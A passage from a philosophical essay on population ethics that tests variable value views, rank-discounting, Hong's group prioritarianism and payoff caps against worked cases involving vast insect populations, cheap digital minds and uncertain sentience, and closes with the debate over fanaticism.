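Ann can create one being at welfare 0, who will be dead before Ben chooses, or one at −1, who will live alongside the beings Ben creates. Ben can create three beings at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the being at 0, Ben ignores it and creates the one at 6, which gives an average of 3 by Ann's count. If she creates the being at −1, Ben has to include it, so he gets a higher average by creating the three at 5, and that average is 3.5. Ann therefore creates the being at −1, although both of them would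 have preferred the being at 0 followed by the three at 5.

Ignoring the past would still leave a background population. Most choices barely change how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of those animals at 10^12 if only mammals count, or 10^14 if all vertebrates do.

A large background population also makes these views easy to manipulate. Suppose that people in our galaxy follow average utilitarianism and people in the Andromeda galaxy follow the total view. The Andromedans could create vast numbers of small creatures with bland lives of near-zero welfare and send us the evidence, and we would then start acting like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas do not think this counts heavily against a moral theory, since almost every agent can be exploited somehow. It is a more serious problem for an objective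 that a real institution has to use, because anyone who wanted easily created minds to count in full could do the same thing by creating vast numbers of them in software.

Raising the ceiling does not solve the problem. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) imagine an enormous future population, most of it much better off than we are, and require only that adding one happy present-day professor should not make history worse. To meet that condition, g has to bend very slowly. The resulting view ranks 1.3 trillion people above 10 billion people who each have 100 times their welfare. The total view would do so at just over a trillion. This calculation includes only humans, but animals already use up any ceiling low enough to matter for humans, and a ceiling high enough to leave room for the animals gives nearly the plain sum.

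### Choosing the critical level directly

A designer could instead fix the critical level in advance and add up each individual's welfare minus that level. This keeps separability, because the level no longer depends on who else exists. The many-insects case gives the same result as before, since every option contains the same beings and the same total is subtracted from each. In the cheap-minds case, a level of 0.5 gives the 100 humans a score of 50 and the 10 million small minds a score of −4.9 million. The 1,000 minds at welfare 100 score 99,500 and still rank first by a wide margin.

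The drawback of this approach is the negative score, which makes ten million mildly contented minds come out worse than 40,000 beings in torment at −100. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that a level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion would probably put most animals below it, so the world would be better without nearly all of them. A future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which copies of human minds do most of the work and many last only minutes or hours, would also count as bad. Setting a lower level for ants than for humans would avoid counting ants' lives as bad, but then enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any human population.

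### Weighting by rank

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, limit the effect of numbers in another way. Their rule lines everyone up from the worst off to the best off and gives each place in the line a smaller weight than the one before. In its simplest form,

value = β × w₁ + β² × w₂ + β³ × w₃ + …

where w₁ is the welfare of the worst-off individual, w₂ that of the next, and β is a number between 0 and 1. (The full version also includes a critical-level parameter and a function that transforms welfare.) If β is 0.99, the weights never add up to more than 99, so any number of people at level 1 score less than 99. Ten people at level 100 score about 947. In later work, Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, present the rule as a middle course between letting the single worst-off person decide everything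 and letting unlimited numbers of better-off people do so.

This makes the domination by insects worse. An insect's lifetime welfare is presumably much closer to zero than a typical human's, so in the many-insects case a trillion insects rank ahead of most humans. Only a human whose life was worse than any insect's would rank first. If β is one trillionth below 1, each human gets a weight of about 0.37, while the insects average 0.63. The human option then scores 368 and the insect option 632,000, so the insects' advantage rises from 1,000 to 1 to about 1,700 to 1. If the discount is ten times as large, the advantage exceeds two million to 1.

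Rank-discounting does better against super-beneficiaries. Suppose the digital minds already exist and are better off than the humans. With β at 0.99, someone 688 places further back in the ranking has less than a thousandth of the weight. A unit of resources therefore does more good for a human than for a mind that far behind, despite the minds' thousandfold efficiency. Insects at the front of the ranking reduce both weights by the same factor, so they don't change this comparison.

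But Tarsney and Thomas show that a large background population is a problem for this rule too, because the rule approaches one that gives absolute priority to whoever is worse off. A tiny benefit to one individual can then outweigh an enormous benefit to another who is slightly better off. Keeping the weights above some positive minimum avoids this, but the rule then approaches the total view, at least for lives no worse than the worst in the background.

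They also derive what they call the snobbish conclusion. Suppose 1,200 people live at level 100 and β is 0.99. Adding one person at 99.9 puts that person at the front of the line and moves everyone else back a place. The value changes by

100 × β^1201 − 0.1 × β

which is about −0.1. So the new life makes the world worse, although it is excellent and harms nobody. No number of further lives at level 101 can make up for it, because they would all join the back of the line, where the weights are close to zero. "This seems crazy to us", Tarsney and Thomas write.

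Reversing the line, so that the best off get the most weight, would put humans ahead of insects. Theodore Sider described a rule that does this for lives worth living, and Bossert and colleagues set out its formula. Suppose the 1,000 humans and trillion insects are the only beings, all have good lives, and each being in line gets 0.99 times the weight of the one before (β = 0.99). The human option then scores about 100 and the insect option about four billionths. This goes too far, because almost no benefit to the insects could outweigh a small convenience for the humans. The rule would also put super-beneficiaries ahead of us. Sider rejected it because it can favour an unequal population over an equal one with more welfare.

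### Dependence on unaffected lives

Variable value views and rank-discounting both violate separability. The best-known objection on this ground uses an example about ancient Egypt. Suppose a couple could have a child who would live well. On the average view, whether the birth would be good depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because if they were happy enough, the child would lower the average across history. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) credits the objection to Jeff McMahan and the Egyptian example to Parfit. The simplest way to avoid the objection is to accept full separability, which together with a few other common assumptions leads back to adding, whether through the total view, a critical-level view, or a sum that gives extra weight to the worse off.

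Once animals count, the couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know about the welfare of prehistoric fish as well as Egyptians, and Mogensen notes that they would also have to speculate about life on other planets. The background average is the critical level, above which an added life counts as an improvement. If that average is negative, adding lives that are not worth living counts as an improvement as long as they are less bad than the average. Parfit illustrated this with a hell in which tyrants torment most people and will torment any children slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children.

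Most philosophers find it absurd that adding miserable lives could be good because it raises average welfare, but the public may be less sure. Mogensen reports that in a survey he ran with colleagues, people comparing specific populations tended to approve of such additions. When asked about the idea in the abstract, they leaned against it, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral.

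A positive average causes the opposite problem. Suppose 1,000 people live at level 100. Adding ten people at level 1 lowers the average to 99.0, while adding one person at −100 lowers it only to 99.8. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person whose life is not worth living. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. Bossert and colleagues prove that every view in a broad class, including variable value views and rank-discounting, implies at least one of the sadistic and repugnant conclusions, given a mild condition on how the view treats very large populations.

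### The badness of mass suffering

Capping the total value of good lives usually also caps the total badness of terrible ones. In the first example of g, with K at 10 billion, 10 billion beings at −100 score −500 billion and 10 trillion score −999 billion, so multiplying the victims by 1,000 only roughly doubles the badness. With rank-discounting at β = 0.99, no number of beings at −100 can score below −9,900, and the first 688 account for more than 99.9% of that limit.

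Under variable value views, a large background population with welfare near zero makes both extra suffering and extra happiness count almost linearly. A designer therefore cannot rely on the background to restore the badness of mass suffering while the ceiling still limits the value of adding happy minds that are easy to create. Rank-discounting still limits how much extra suffering counts when the sufferers are worse off than everyone in the background, because it ranks them first however large the background is.

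In comments at a conference, Hurka later suggested removing the ceiling whenever average welfare is negative (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001, *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*). A world of pure misery then gets worse in proportion to its size, but the ceiling still applies to suffering in a world whose average is positive. If wild animals make the real average slightly negative, as Tarsney and Thomas think plausible, the ceiling disappears and the formula simply adds up everyone's welfare.

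## Giving each group its own diminishing returns

Variable value views put everyone into a single population, so a large enough number of well-off digital minds crowds out humans. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong 2024) applies diminishing returns to each group separately. The rule adds up the welfare within each group, gives additional welfare less weight as the group's total grows, and then sums the results across groups. Hong developed it for a future with super-beneficiaries, and the numbers in the cheap-minds case come from that paper.

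### Why other views accept replacement

Hong argues against a principle called beneficent replacement, which holds that replacing a happy human with ten digital minds, each with 100 times the human's welfare, always makes the world better. If we start with 100 humans and make this swap 100 times, we end up with 1,000 digital minds and no humans. If every swap is an improvement, and improvements add up, this final world is better than any of the mixtures along the way.

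Each swap is acceptable on the total view because 1,000 units of welfare replace one, and on the average view because the digital minds raise the average. If the human's welfare is 1, the swap is also acceptable on a critical-level view unless the critical level is above 111, in which case even the digital minds' lives would count as losses.

Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, looks more promising but can still let numerous beings dominate. Prioritarians usually apply a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to each individual's welfare before adding. With a square root, a human at welfare 1 contributes 1, while ten digital minds at 100 contribute 10 each. Replacing the human with the digital minds is then 100 times as good as keeping the human, instead of 1,000 times. The replacement would still be better under a rule that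 ignored all welfare above the human maximum, because ten beings at that maximum count for more than one.

Ordinary prioritarianism gives especially great weight to tiny minds. The ten minds at 100 have the same total welfare as 100,000 minds at 0.01, but under the square root the small minds score 10,000 and the large ones score 100. Francis (2022) argues that prioritarians are implicitly committed to this kind of result, in which less total welfare spread thinly over more beings can be better. In the many-insects case, suppose each human starts at welfare 1 and each insect at a millionth, so that the benefits double each recipient's welfare. The insect option's lead then grows from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of a million.

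On strong person-affecting views, a world can be better only if it is better for someone. Of the views Hong considers, only these reject beneficent replacement. But they imply that the all-digital world is incomparable with the others, and Hong wants a view that ranks it as worse.

### One curve per group

With two groups, Hong's formula is

value = g(total human welfare) + g(total digital welfare)

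where g is concave. The more welfare a group already has, the less an extra unit for that group adds.

Hong motivates the formula with examples about human groups and animals. In one, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare each per year, while a mall on the same land would give 1,000 humans 1 unit each and wipe out the bears. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet many people would choose the reserve. Hong explains that choice by welfare alone, whereas most people would cite the value of biodiversity. Hong reasons that if fairness favours the worse off of two individuals, it also favours the worse off of two groups.

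In the cheap-minds case, let x be the resources that go to humans and y the resources that go to digital minds, with x + y = 100. With a square root, the task is to maximise

√x + √(1,000y)

At the best split, moving a little more in either direction gains nothing, so the last bit of resources adds equally on both sides:

1 ÷ (2√x) = √1,000 ÷ (2√y)

This gives y = 1,000x, so humans get 1/1,001 of the resources, or about 0.1%. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get 0.01%. Hong notes that Shulman and Bostrom had guessed this figure.

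With a logarithm, the task is to maximise

ln x + ln(1,000y) = ln x + ln y + ln 1,000

The last term is the same for every split, so the efficiency of digital minds doesn't affect which split is best. The rest of the expression is largest when x = y = 50.

The square root and the logarithm belong to a family of functions that economists use to set how much priority the worse off get. *Eigenism* (2026) applies this family to individuals, with a parameter p that ranges from 0, where the function is a straight line, to 1, where it is a logarithm. The formula also works for groups and for p above 1. If digital minds are k times as efficient as humans, they get k^((1−p)/p) times as many resources.

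| p | Humans' share when k = 1,000 | Total welfare given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001% | almost none |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 97% |

The reasons for caring about groups don't support one row over another. Hong calls the view a sketch of a family of views and picks the square root because it is simple. In practice, a designer would probably decide what share humans should have and then choose the p that gives that share.

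The square root protects humans only weakly. Giving everything to the digital minds scores 316.2 and the best split scores 316.4, so an extra tenth of a unit of resources for the digital minds would make up for the loss of every human. The human share in the best split is also only 0.1 units, which sustains nobody if each human needs a whole unit. In that case, keeping one human scores higher than keeping none only when there are more than about 250 units to divide.

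The logarithm has the opposite fault, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no benefit to humans could justify losing the last polar bear. Adding 1 to each total before taking the logarithm removes the infinity and barely changes the even split. But humanity's total welfare would still have to grow about 500-fold to make up for the loss of 100 bears with 5 units of welfare each. An even split would also give 50 of the 100 units of resources to a kind of mind that got only a billionth as much welfare as humans from each unit.

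### The many-insects case

Here the result depends on how much welfare each group already has. Suppose there are 10^10 humans with 1 unit each and, using Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's figures, 10^19 insects with a millionth of a unit each. The human total is then 10^10 and the insect total is 10^13. A small benefit b to a group with total W adds about b ÷ (2√W) with a square root and b ÷ W with a logarithm.

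| Option | Plain sum | Square root | Logarithm (in ten-millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human option | 1,000 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| Insect option | 1,000,000 | 0.158 | 1.0 |
| Mixed option | 800,900 | 0.131 | 1.7 |

With the square root, the insect option still ranks first, but its lead over the human option falls from 1,000:1 to about 32:1. With the logarithm, those two options tie because each raises its group's total by one part in ten million. The mixed option, a compromise that the plain sum rules out, then beats both by a wide margin.

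The logarithm also makes it less important to know how much an insect can feel. If every insect had ten times as much welfare as we thought, both the benefit and the insect total would be ten times as large, and the score would stay the same. But errors in the number of insects matter a great deal. If we count only the 5 × 10^16 ground-living ants, their total is 5 × 10^10, and the insect option leads by 200 to 1 with the logarithm and about 450 to 1 with the square root. So the rule limits insects' influence only if a great many insects have good lives, including those the choice doesn't affect.

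Hong sets aside doubt about who has welfare, but a decision-maker in the doubtful-insects case could weight each view's scores by how likely she thinks that view is to be true. If diminishing returns follow a square root, the insect option still ranks first, narrowly ahead of the mixed option. Under a logarithm, the mixed option ranks first with a score of 1.06, followed by the human option at 1 and the insect option at 0.2.

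### When insect lives are bad

All of this assumes that insects' lives are good on balance. If most insects die young and in pain, their total welfare could be −10^13, and they would be by far the worse-off group.

Square roots and logarithms are undefined for negative totals, so the designer needs another concave function. A concave function never gets steeper as it rises, so it is at least as steep at the insect total of −10^13 as at the human total of 10^10. A unit for insects therefore counts at least as much as a unit for humans, and the insect option leads by at least 1,000 to 1. Adding 2 × 10^13 to each total before taking the square root, for example, gives a lead of about 1,400 to 1, so the safeguard makes the domination worse.

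The problem starts before the total turns negative. If insect lives are so nearly neutral that their total is only 10^7, the insect option raises that total by a tenth, and the logarithm then gives it a lead of nearly a million to 1. Since nobody knows whether the average insect's life is slightly good or slightly bad, a designer using this rule can't know whether it will protect humans or do the opposite.

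Someone who thinks suffering deserves priority may welcome that result. But it means group prioritarianism gives priority to the group with the lower total welfare, which isn't necessarily the smaller group or the human one.

### Who draws the boundaries

The rule gives the same ranking as the total view if everyone belongs to one group, and it becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a group. Both views accept beneficent replacement, so any protection for humans comes from using groups larger than one individual but smaller than the whole population.

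Hong suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the features separating groups should help explain large differences in welfare. Being a super-beneficiary is such a feature, unlike having a surname that starts with K. But Hong does not make this a requirement, since Cantonese speakers in China may deserve their own schools even if they are as well off as everyone else. Humans surrounded by AI systems with human levels of welfare might likewise count as a separate minority.

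An opponent could define a group as everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare, and do the same for everyone else. Hong replies that we can't say which groups matter without consulting our judgments about which distributions are better. Hong compares this to the philosopher David Lewis's account of statements like "if A had happened, B would have happened." Lewis explained them by what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and we judge which worlds are most similar partly by asking which of these statements are true. Similarly, we can reject Bob's group because nobody thinks benefits matter more when they go to people with exactly Bob's welfare.

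That is a reasonable defence of a philosophical theory, but it doesn't help much in designing an objective, which has to rank cases that nobody has judged yet. If people draw the group boundaries to fit the answers they already like, they can't use the rule to test those answers. The rule of thumb doesn't settle whether ants and beetles are one group or two. It might also divide humans by country, since country of birth helps to explain large differences in welfare. With a logarithm, 200 equal human groups would together get 99.5% of the resources if there were only one digital group.

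Kim (2025), in *Aggregation, trade-offs, and uncertainties in AI wellbeing*, finds that our intuitions differ depending on whether the subject is a human or an AI, and suggests that species identity may matter morally. This could support treating humans and AIs as separate groups, although bias in our own favour would produce the same difference. Kim prefers to discount AI welfare for uncertainty, including about whether it exists and about the identity of its subjects.

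Another question is whether groups can have interests at all. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* accepts that an organised body such as a club might matter in its own right, but not that a mere collection of people born in a certain period might. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (2025) defends group well-being as a value distinct from the good of individuals, based partly on structures such as a species' social organisation. This view may fit polar bears, but it gives no obvious reason to take the square root of a species' total welfare.

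### Splitting a group

Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, worries about "fission-fusion monsters", AI persons who can divide and merge at will. Under Hong's rule, if such a being became two, each with half its welfare, its group's total welfare would stay the same, and so would the score.

Dividing a group, however, would favor its members. If digital minds counted as ten equal groups, the human share would fall from 0.1% to 0.01% with the square root and from a half to one eleventh with the logarithm. In the many-insects case, splitting the insects into 100 equal groups would give them a 100-to-1 lead instead of a tie under the logarithm.

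Hong gives an uglier example. Suppose a society has a total welfare of 1,000, half of it belonging to bald people. As a single group, its score is √1,000, or 31.6. The others then begin to oppress the bald, which splits the society into two groups. If the bald lose 100 of their 500 units, the score rises to √500 + √400, or 42.4. The oppressors could destroy more than four-fifths of bald people's welfare before the score fell below its original level.

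To block this, Hong adopts the strong group-affecting principle, under which worlds that contain different groups are incomparable. On this view, we have reason to make groups happier, but the happiness a new group would have is no reason to create it. Creating a group by oppression therefore doesn't make the world better, but Hong admits that it doesn't make the world worse either. The principle makes no exception for miserable groups, so creating a new kind of digital mind that lives in torment would not make the world worse. A weaker version would treat effects on groups as one consideration among several. Hong rejects it because gains in total welfare might then outweigh the loss of humanity.

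Hong limits what the principle implies by appealing to the fact that the human group already exists. A world with only humans is incomparable with one where humans and digital minds live together, or with one where digital minds have replaced humans. But the two worlds with digital minds both contain the human group at some point in their history, so they are comparable under the rule, and the replacement ranks as worse.

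We can use the rule to decide how to share resources once digital minds exist, but not whether to create them. Creating a single digital mind would not count as making anything worse. Once that mind existed, though, it would be best under the square-root version of the rule to move 99.9% of resources to its group.

One could also rerun the replacement argument, treating each batch of ten digital minds as a new group. Each step would then be neither better nor worse. Hong answers that we could not really do this, because we would have to treat every batch completely differently socially. That seems too confident, since a company could build many kinds of digital mind with different designs, roles and levels of welfare.

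The principle doesn't help when people move between existing groups. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* raises this problem for a view that averages welfare within each generation and adds up the averages. In its example, three people have welfare 11, 21 and 31. The people at 21 and 31 are born in one period, with an average of 26, and the person at 11 is born in a later period, so the sum is 37. If the middle person is instead born in the later period and everyone is worse off by 1, the averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45.

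A similar example counts against Hong's view, which uses each group's total welfare. Suppose 90 people speak one language and 10 another, all at welfare 10. If we add the square roots of the group totals, the score is √900 + √100, or 40. Then 40 people switch to the minority language, and the upheaval lowers everyone's welfare to 9. Each group now has 50 members and a total of 450, so the score rises to 42.4. The same people and the same groups exist in both outcomes, so the strong group-affecting principle permits the comparison, and the rule favours the second outcome even though it is worse for everyone. Hong could avoid this by letting only permanent features define groups, but that would exclude the Cantonese speakers.

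### A group's past

Group totals can include the dead. In Hong's example, Asim is Egyptian, Brandon is not, and they are equally well off. If ancient Egypt had a golden age, the rule favors giving a chocolate bar to Brandon, because past welfare raises the Egyptians' total and so makes further benefits to them count for less. This resembles the Egyptology objection to the average view, but Hong finds it less troubling because the rule never implies that helping someone, or continuing a group, makes the world worse. Hong also counts sensitivity to history as a strength, since it explains why a group may be owed reparations even after its members have caught up with everyone else.

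Counting past lives could decide whether humans or insects take priority. Suppose it multiplies the human total by ten and the insect total by a million. Under the logarithm, the tie becomes a lead of 100,000 to 1 for humans. Under the square root, a lead of 32 to 1 for insects becomes a lead of 10 to 1 for humans. If past insects mostly suffered, counting them shifts the result towards insects instead. A designer could count only the living, but would then lose Hong's explanation of reparations.

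### The few and the masses

Hong finds another case especially worrying. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or add one new royal with an okay life. If the Masses are numerous enough and g is concave enough, the rule favours adding the royal, because the Masses' larger total makes them count as the better-off group.

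Neither of Hong's own functions is concave enough to produce this bad result. With the logarithm, doubling the Masses' welfare always adds 0.69, while adding an okay life to a very happy group adds almost nothing. A more concave function, such as −1/W, does produce it. If five royals have 1,000 units of welfare each and a newcomer to their group would have 10, adding the newcomer counts for more than doubling the Masses' welfare once the Masses' total exceeds about 1.25 million.

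But the logarithm already gives bad results in smaller choices. If the Masses have a billion units in total and the royals have 5,000, one more unit for a royal counts 200,000 times as much as one more for a member of the Masses. An objective that weighted human beings this way would be hard to defend as impartial.

One of Hong's suggested replies is to measure each group's welfare with a variable value view, so that the Masses no longer look well off because of their size. In the many-insects case, capping each group's effective size at 10 billion does make the insects the worse-off group, but also shrinks the value of helping them. With the square root, the insects' lead of 32 to 1 becomes a human lead of about 700 to 1.

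The other reply is to accept the result. Much like Sebo, Hong points out that we are the Few compared with insects and would be the Masses compared with super-beneficiaries, so a rule that always favoured either side could leave us with nothing. Hong considers group prioritarianism a reasonable middle ground and accepts some unintuitive results "for the sake of human survival".

Hong's original case assumes very efficient minds, which may take time to arrive. Participants in the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would need breakthroughs unlikely to come within ten years of the first digital mind, and that developers might prefer many smaller, cheaper systems. Under the group total, a few minds with huge capacity count the same as many small ones if they get the same welfare from each unit of resources, so humans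 would keep the same share either way.

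## Capping value when sentience is uncertain

Hong's rule gives each group its own curve. A simpler idea is to apply one curve to everyone's combined welfare, so that no amount of welfare can be worth more than a fixed maximum. As long as the curve keeps rising, this cap never changes the ranking of outcomes that are known with certainty, because the outcome with more welfare still gets the higher score. If the decision-maker is sure that insects and digital minds are sentient, the insect option still ranks first in the many-insects case, and humans still get nothing in the cheap-minds case.

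The cap matters under risk, when she scores an option by averaging over what it might achieve. A convenient version is

value = 10,000 × (1 − e^(−W/10,000))

where W is the welfare gained and e is about 2.718. Small gains count almost in full, so 1,000 units are worth 952. After that the curve flattens. A gain of 10,000 units is worth 6,321, a gain of 100,000 is worth 9,999.5, and nothing is worth more than 10,000.

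### Pascal's bugging

In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to bring back more tomorrow. You doubt it, so the stranger keeps raising the promised sum. If you maximise expected value and the promised sum grows faster than your confidence shrinks, you eventually have to pay the $10.

Sebo replaces the mugger with microbes in what he calls Pascal's bugging. One of his examples is the nematode, a microscopic worm with about 300 neurons. Suppose there is a tiny chance that microbes are sentient, and that each has a tiny amount of welfare if they are. With enough microbes, their total expected welfare exceeds everyone else's. The arithmetic is the same as for a tiny chance of creating a vast future population, except that the microbes certainly exist and only their sentience is in doubt. Sebo thinks it would be rash to set the probability of microbe sentience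 at exactly zero, and that utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory. He also mentions rejecting fanaticism as an alternative.

Capping the value an outcome can have can keep very numerous beings from dominating when their sentience is uncertain. Suppose a programme for microbes has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 10^18 units of welfare. Without a cap, its expected value is 10^9 units, a million times that of giving one unit to each of 1,000 humans. If the payoff is capped at 10,000 units, the expected value falls to 0.00001, and a certain benefit of one unit to one person counts for 100,000 times as much. Adding more microbes makes no difference, since the payoff is already at the cap.

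### The doubtful cases

Insects are a harder test because the probability that they are sentient isn't tiny. Here, the 20% in the doubtful-insects case is the chance that insects are sentient, on the assumption that they matter if they are.

| Option | Plain expected sum | Capped value if insects feel nothing | Capped value if insects are sentient | Expected capped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human option | 1,000 | 952 | 952 | 952 |
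| Insect option | 200,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Mixed option | 160,900 | 861 | 10,000 | 2,689 |

With the cap, the mixed option ranks first. If insects are sentient, it and the insect option both nearly reach the maximum value, so giving up 200,000 units of insect welfare makes almost no difference. If insects feel nothing, the mixed option still helps 900 people. It ranks first at any probability of insect sentience from about 1% to near certainty, whereas without the cap it does so only in a narrow band below 0.45%.

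The cap doesn't make a very large group negligible if it is likely to be sentient. The insect option still scores twice as much as the human option, and it scores higher at any probability of sentience above 9.5%. The result also depends on how high the cap is set. At a 20% probability, the mixed option scores highest if the maximum is between about 450 and 220,000. Below that range the human option scores highest, and above it the insect option does. Nothing in the curve itself justifies choosing one maximum over another.

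Suppose the decision-maker in the cheap-minds case is unsure whether digital minds are sentient. With the cap, the best division gives humans 45 of the 100 units of resources, instead of none, when the probability of sentience is 20%. Humans get 31 units at 50%, 9 at 90%, and none above about 96%. So they get a share only because of doubt about digital sentience, and they would lose it if the evidence for sentience became strong enough.

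### Timid, reckless or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding Pascal's bugging has a drawback. In the paper's example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, with each swap multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 swaps the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21.

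Every theory of how to rank gambles therefore has at least one of three unattractive properties:

- **Timidity.** It sometimes permits passing up an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Recklessness.** It recommends giving up any sure good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently better.
- **Intransitivity.** It sometimes ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

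If a theory isn't timid, there is always some further swap worth taking. If its rankings are also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. The plain expected sum is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical about empirical risks. The cap above is timid. If a year of life counts as one unit, someone using it takes five swaps and refuses the sixth, which would raise the payoff from 100,000 years to a million.

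Beckstead and Thomas find both timidity and recklessness implausible and discuss intransitivity only briefly. One problem with timidity is that it leads to extreme caution, even at ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss gives a long happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 happy years already come close enough to the maximum value, then on a timid view, extending the happy life to 10^80 years isn't worth one extra second of misery on tails.

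Timid theories also imply that some strange long shots are worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. If the reports are true, the world's total value is already near the maximum, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. On a timid theory, that benefit can then be worse than a policy that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

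Recklessness has its own problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units if the first head comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, so by expected value the gamble is better than any prize it could yield. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some weak assumptions, every reckless theory implies that there are gambles like this. Under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite good, however small, is also better than any finite good.

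### Distant lives and repeated choices

A cap on the world's total welfare makes our choices depend on beings we can't affect. In a case adapted from an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, we can choose between a 50% chance of creating a billion units of welfare and a 0.1% chance of creating 100,000. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy contains 100,000 units of welfare exactly when the first gamble would succeed, and none otherwise. With the cap, the first gamble gives the world an expected value of 5,000 and the second gives it 5,010. The cap favors the worse gamble because the better one would add welfare only when the world was already near the maximum.

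Doubt about sentience produces the same pattern without distant galaxies. In the doubtful-insects case, suppose the choice leaves other insects unaffected, and that these have 100,000 units of welfare in total if insects are sentient. If the cap applies to everyone's welfare, the human option adds 761, the mixed option 689 and the insect option only 0.09. The decision-maker has to act as if insects felt nothing, because if they do feel something, the world is already so good that more welfare adds almost nothing. If the other insects' lives are bad instead, with a total of −1,000,000, the insect option ranks first. So a cap on the world's total makes the choice depend on how the average insect's life goes, much as Hong's rule does.

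A designer could avoid this by capping only the welfare gained from each decision, as the calculations for the test cases do. But then the answer depends on how the decisions are divided. Suppose the doubtful-insects case is divided into 1,000 equal parts, each offering a choice between benefiting one human, a billion insects, or a proportionate mixture. In each part, the insect option scores 190, the mixture 155 and the human option 1. Someone who decides one part at a time picks the insects every time, but she would pick the mixture if she decided all the parts together.

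She could keep a running total instead. If each small choice were only between humans and insects, she would then give the first 55 to the insects and the other 945 to the humans. But she would have to decide when the total starts and whether it includes what other people have done.

### The argument over fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. The paper opens with a choice between using $2,000 to save one person from malaria and using it to fund speculative physics research that has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the research can't be the better choice, but distrusts it because people judge small probabilities poorly. For example, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false positive as on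 evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

Wilkinson then argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two defects. Either multiplying all the payoffs by the same number can change which gamble is better, or at some point an imperceptible difference in probability matters more than any difference in the payoff. The cap has the first defect, which is why splitting the doubtful-insects case into 1,000 parts changed the ranking.

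Wilkinson finds the first defect absurd because another human life is worth the same however many lives there already are. This is a good objection to the view that additional welfare is worth less when there is already a lot of it. It is weaker if the cap reflects caution about risk rather than a judgment about how good the outcomes are. But the caution needed is extreme, as the coin-toss example shows.

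Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns the ancient Indus Valley, whose history we know little about. Suppose we reject fanaticism but think that no known fact about the Indus Valley should affect a present choice. Then there is some risky option with a tiny chance of a huge payoff that we would rank no higher than a safe one, whatever archaeologists discovered. But for some kinds of uncertainty about the past, the risky option gives the world a higher chance of reaching every level of total value, so it must be better. We would then have to prefer the risky option today while knowing that further research would change our minds.

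Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that fanatics face the same problem. They rank some gambles above every prize those gambles could yield, so they can hold one gamble, know it is better than another, and still know they will want to swap once they see what they have won. The principle Wilkinson uses against opponents of fanaticism therefore counts against fanaticism too.

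Russell raises a similar problem for the argument about distant galaxies. That argument naturally rests on separability, applied to uncertain background lives as well as known ones. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble paid in happy lives, and let X and Y be two gambles with the same odds but one life fewer in every prize. W is better than either X or Y, so separability implies that two copies of W are better than X and Y together. But we can link the coin tosses so that X and Y together always produce exactly as many lives as two copies of W. If only the number of happy lives matters, the two pairs are then equally good, which contradicts what separability implies.

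A restricted version of the principle, covering only gambles with finitely many outcomes, is consistent and still supports fanaticism, but Russell sees no obvious reason to believe it without believing the full one. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Wilkinson later concedes, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, that the argument fails when it rests on the full principle, but maintains that a more careful version is still compelling. *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (Bottomley and Williamson 2024) continued the debate in the January 2025 issue of *Ethics*.

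For someone designing an objective, the dispute weakens the claim that consistency requires a plain expected sum. But caps still have a practical problem, because they can make a decision depend on insects it doesn't affect, even in a case with only two possibilities and no infinite gambles.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Instead of capping the payoff, one could ignore possibilities whose probability falls below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. With a threshold of one in a million, one would ignore a one-in-a-billion chance that microbes are sentient. But one would still count a 20% chance that insects are sentient, with no cap on the payoff, so the insect option has the highest expected value in the doubtful-insects case, at 200,000 units. The cap at least changes that choice to the mixed option.

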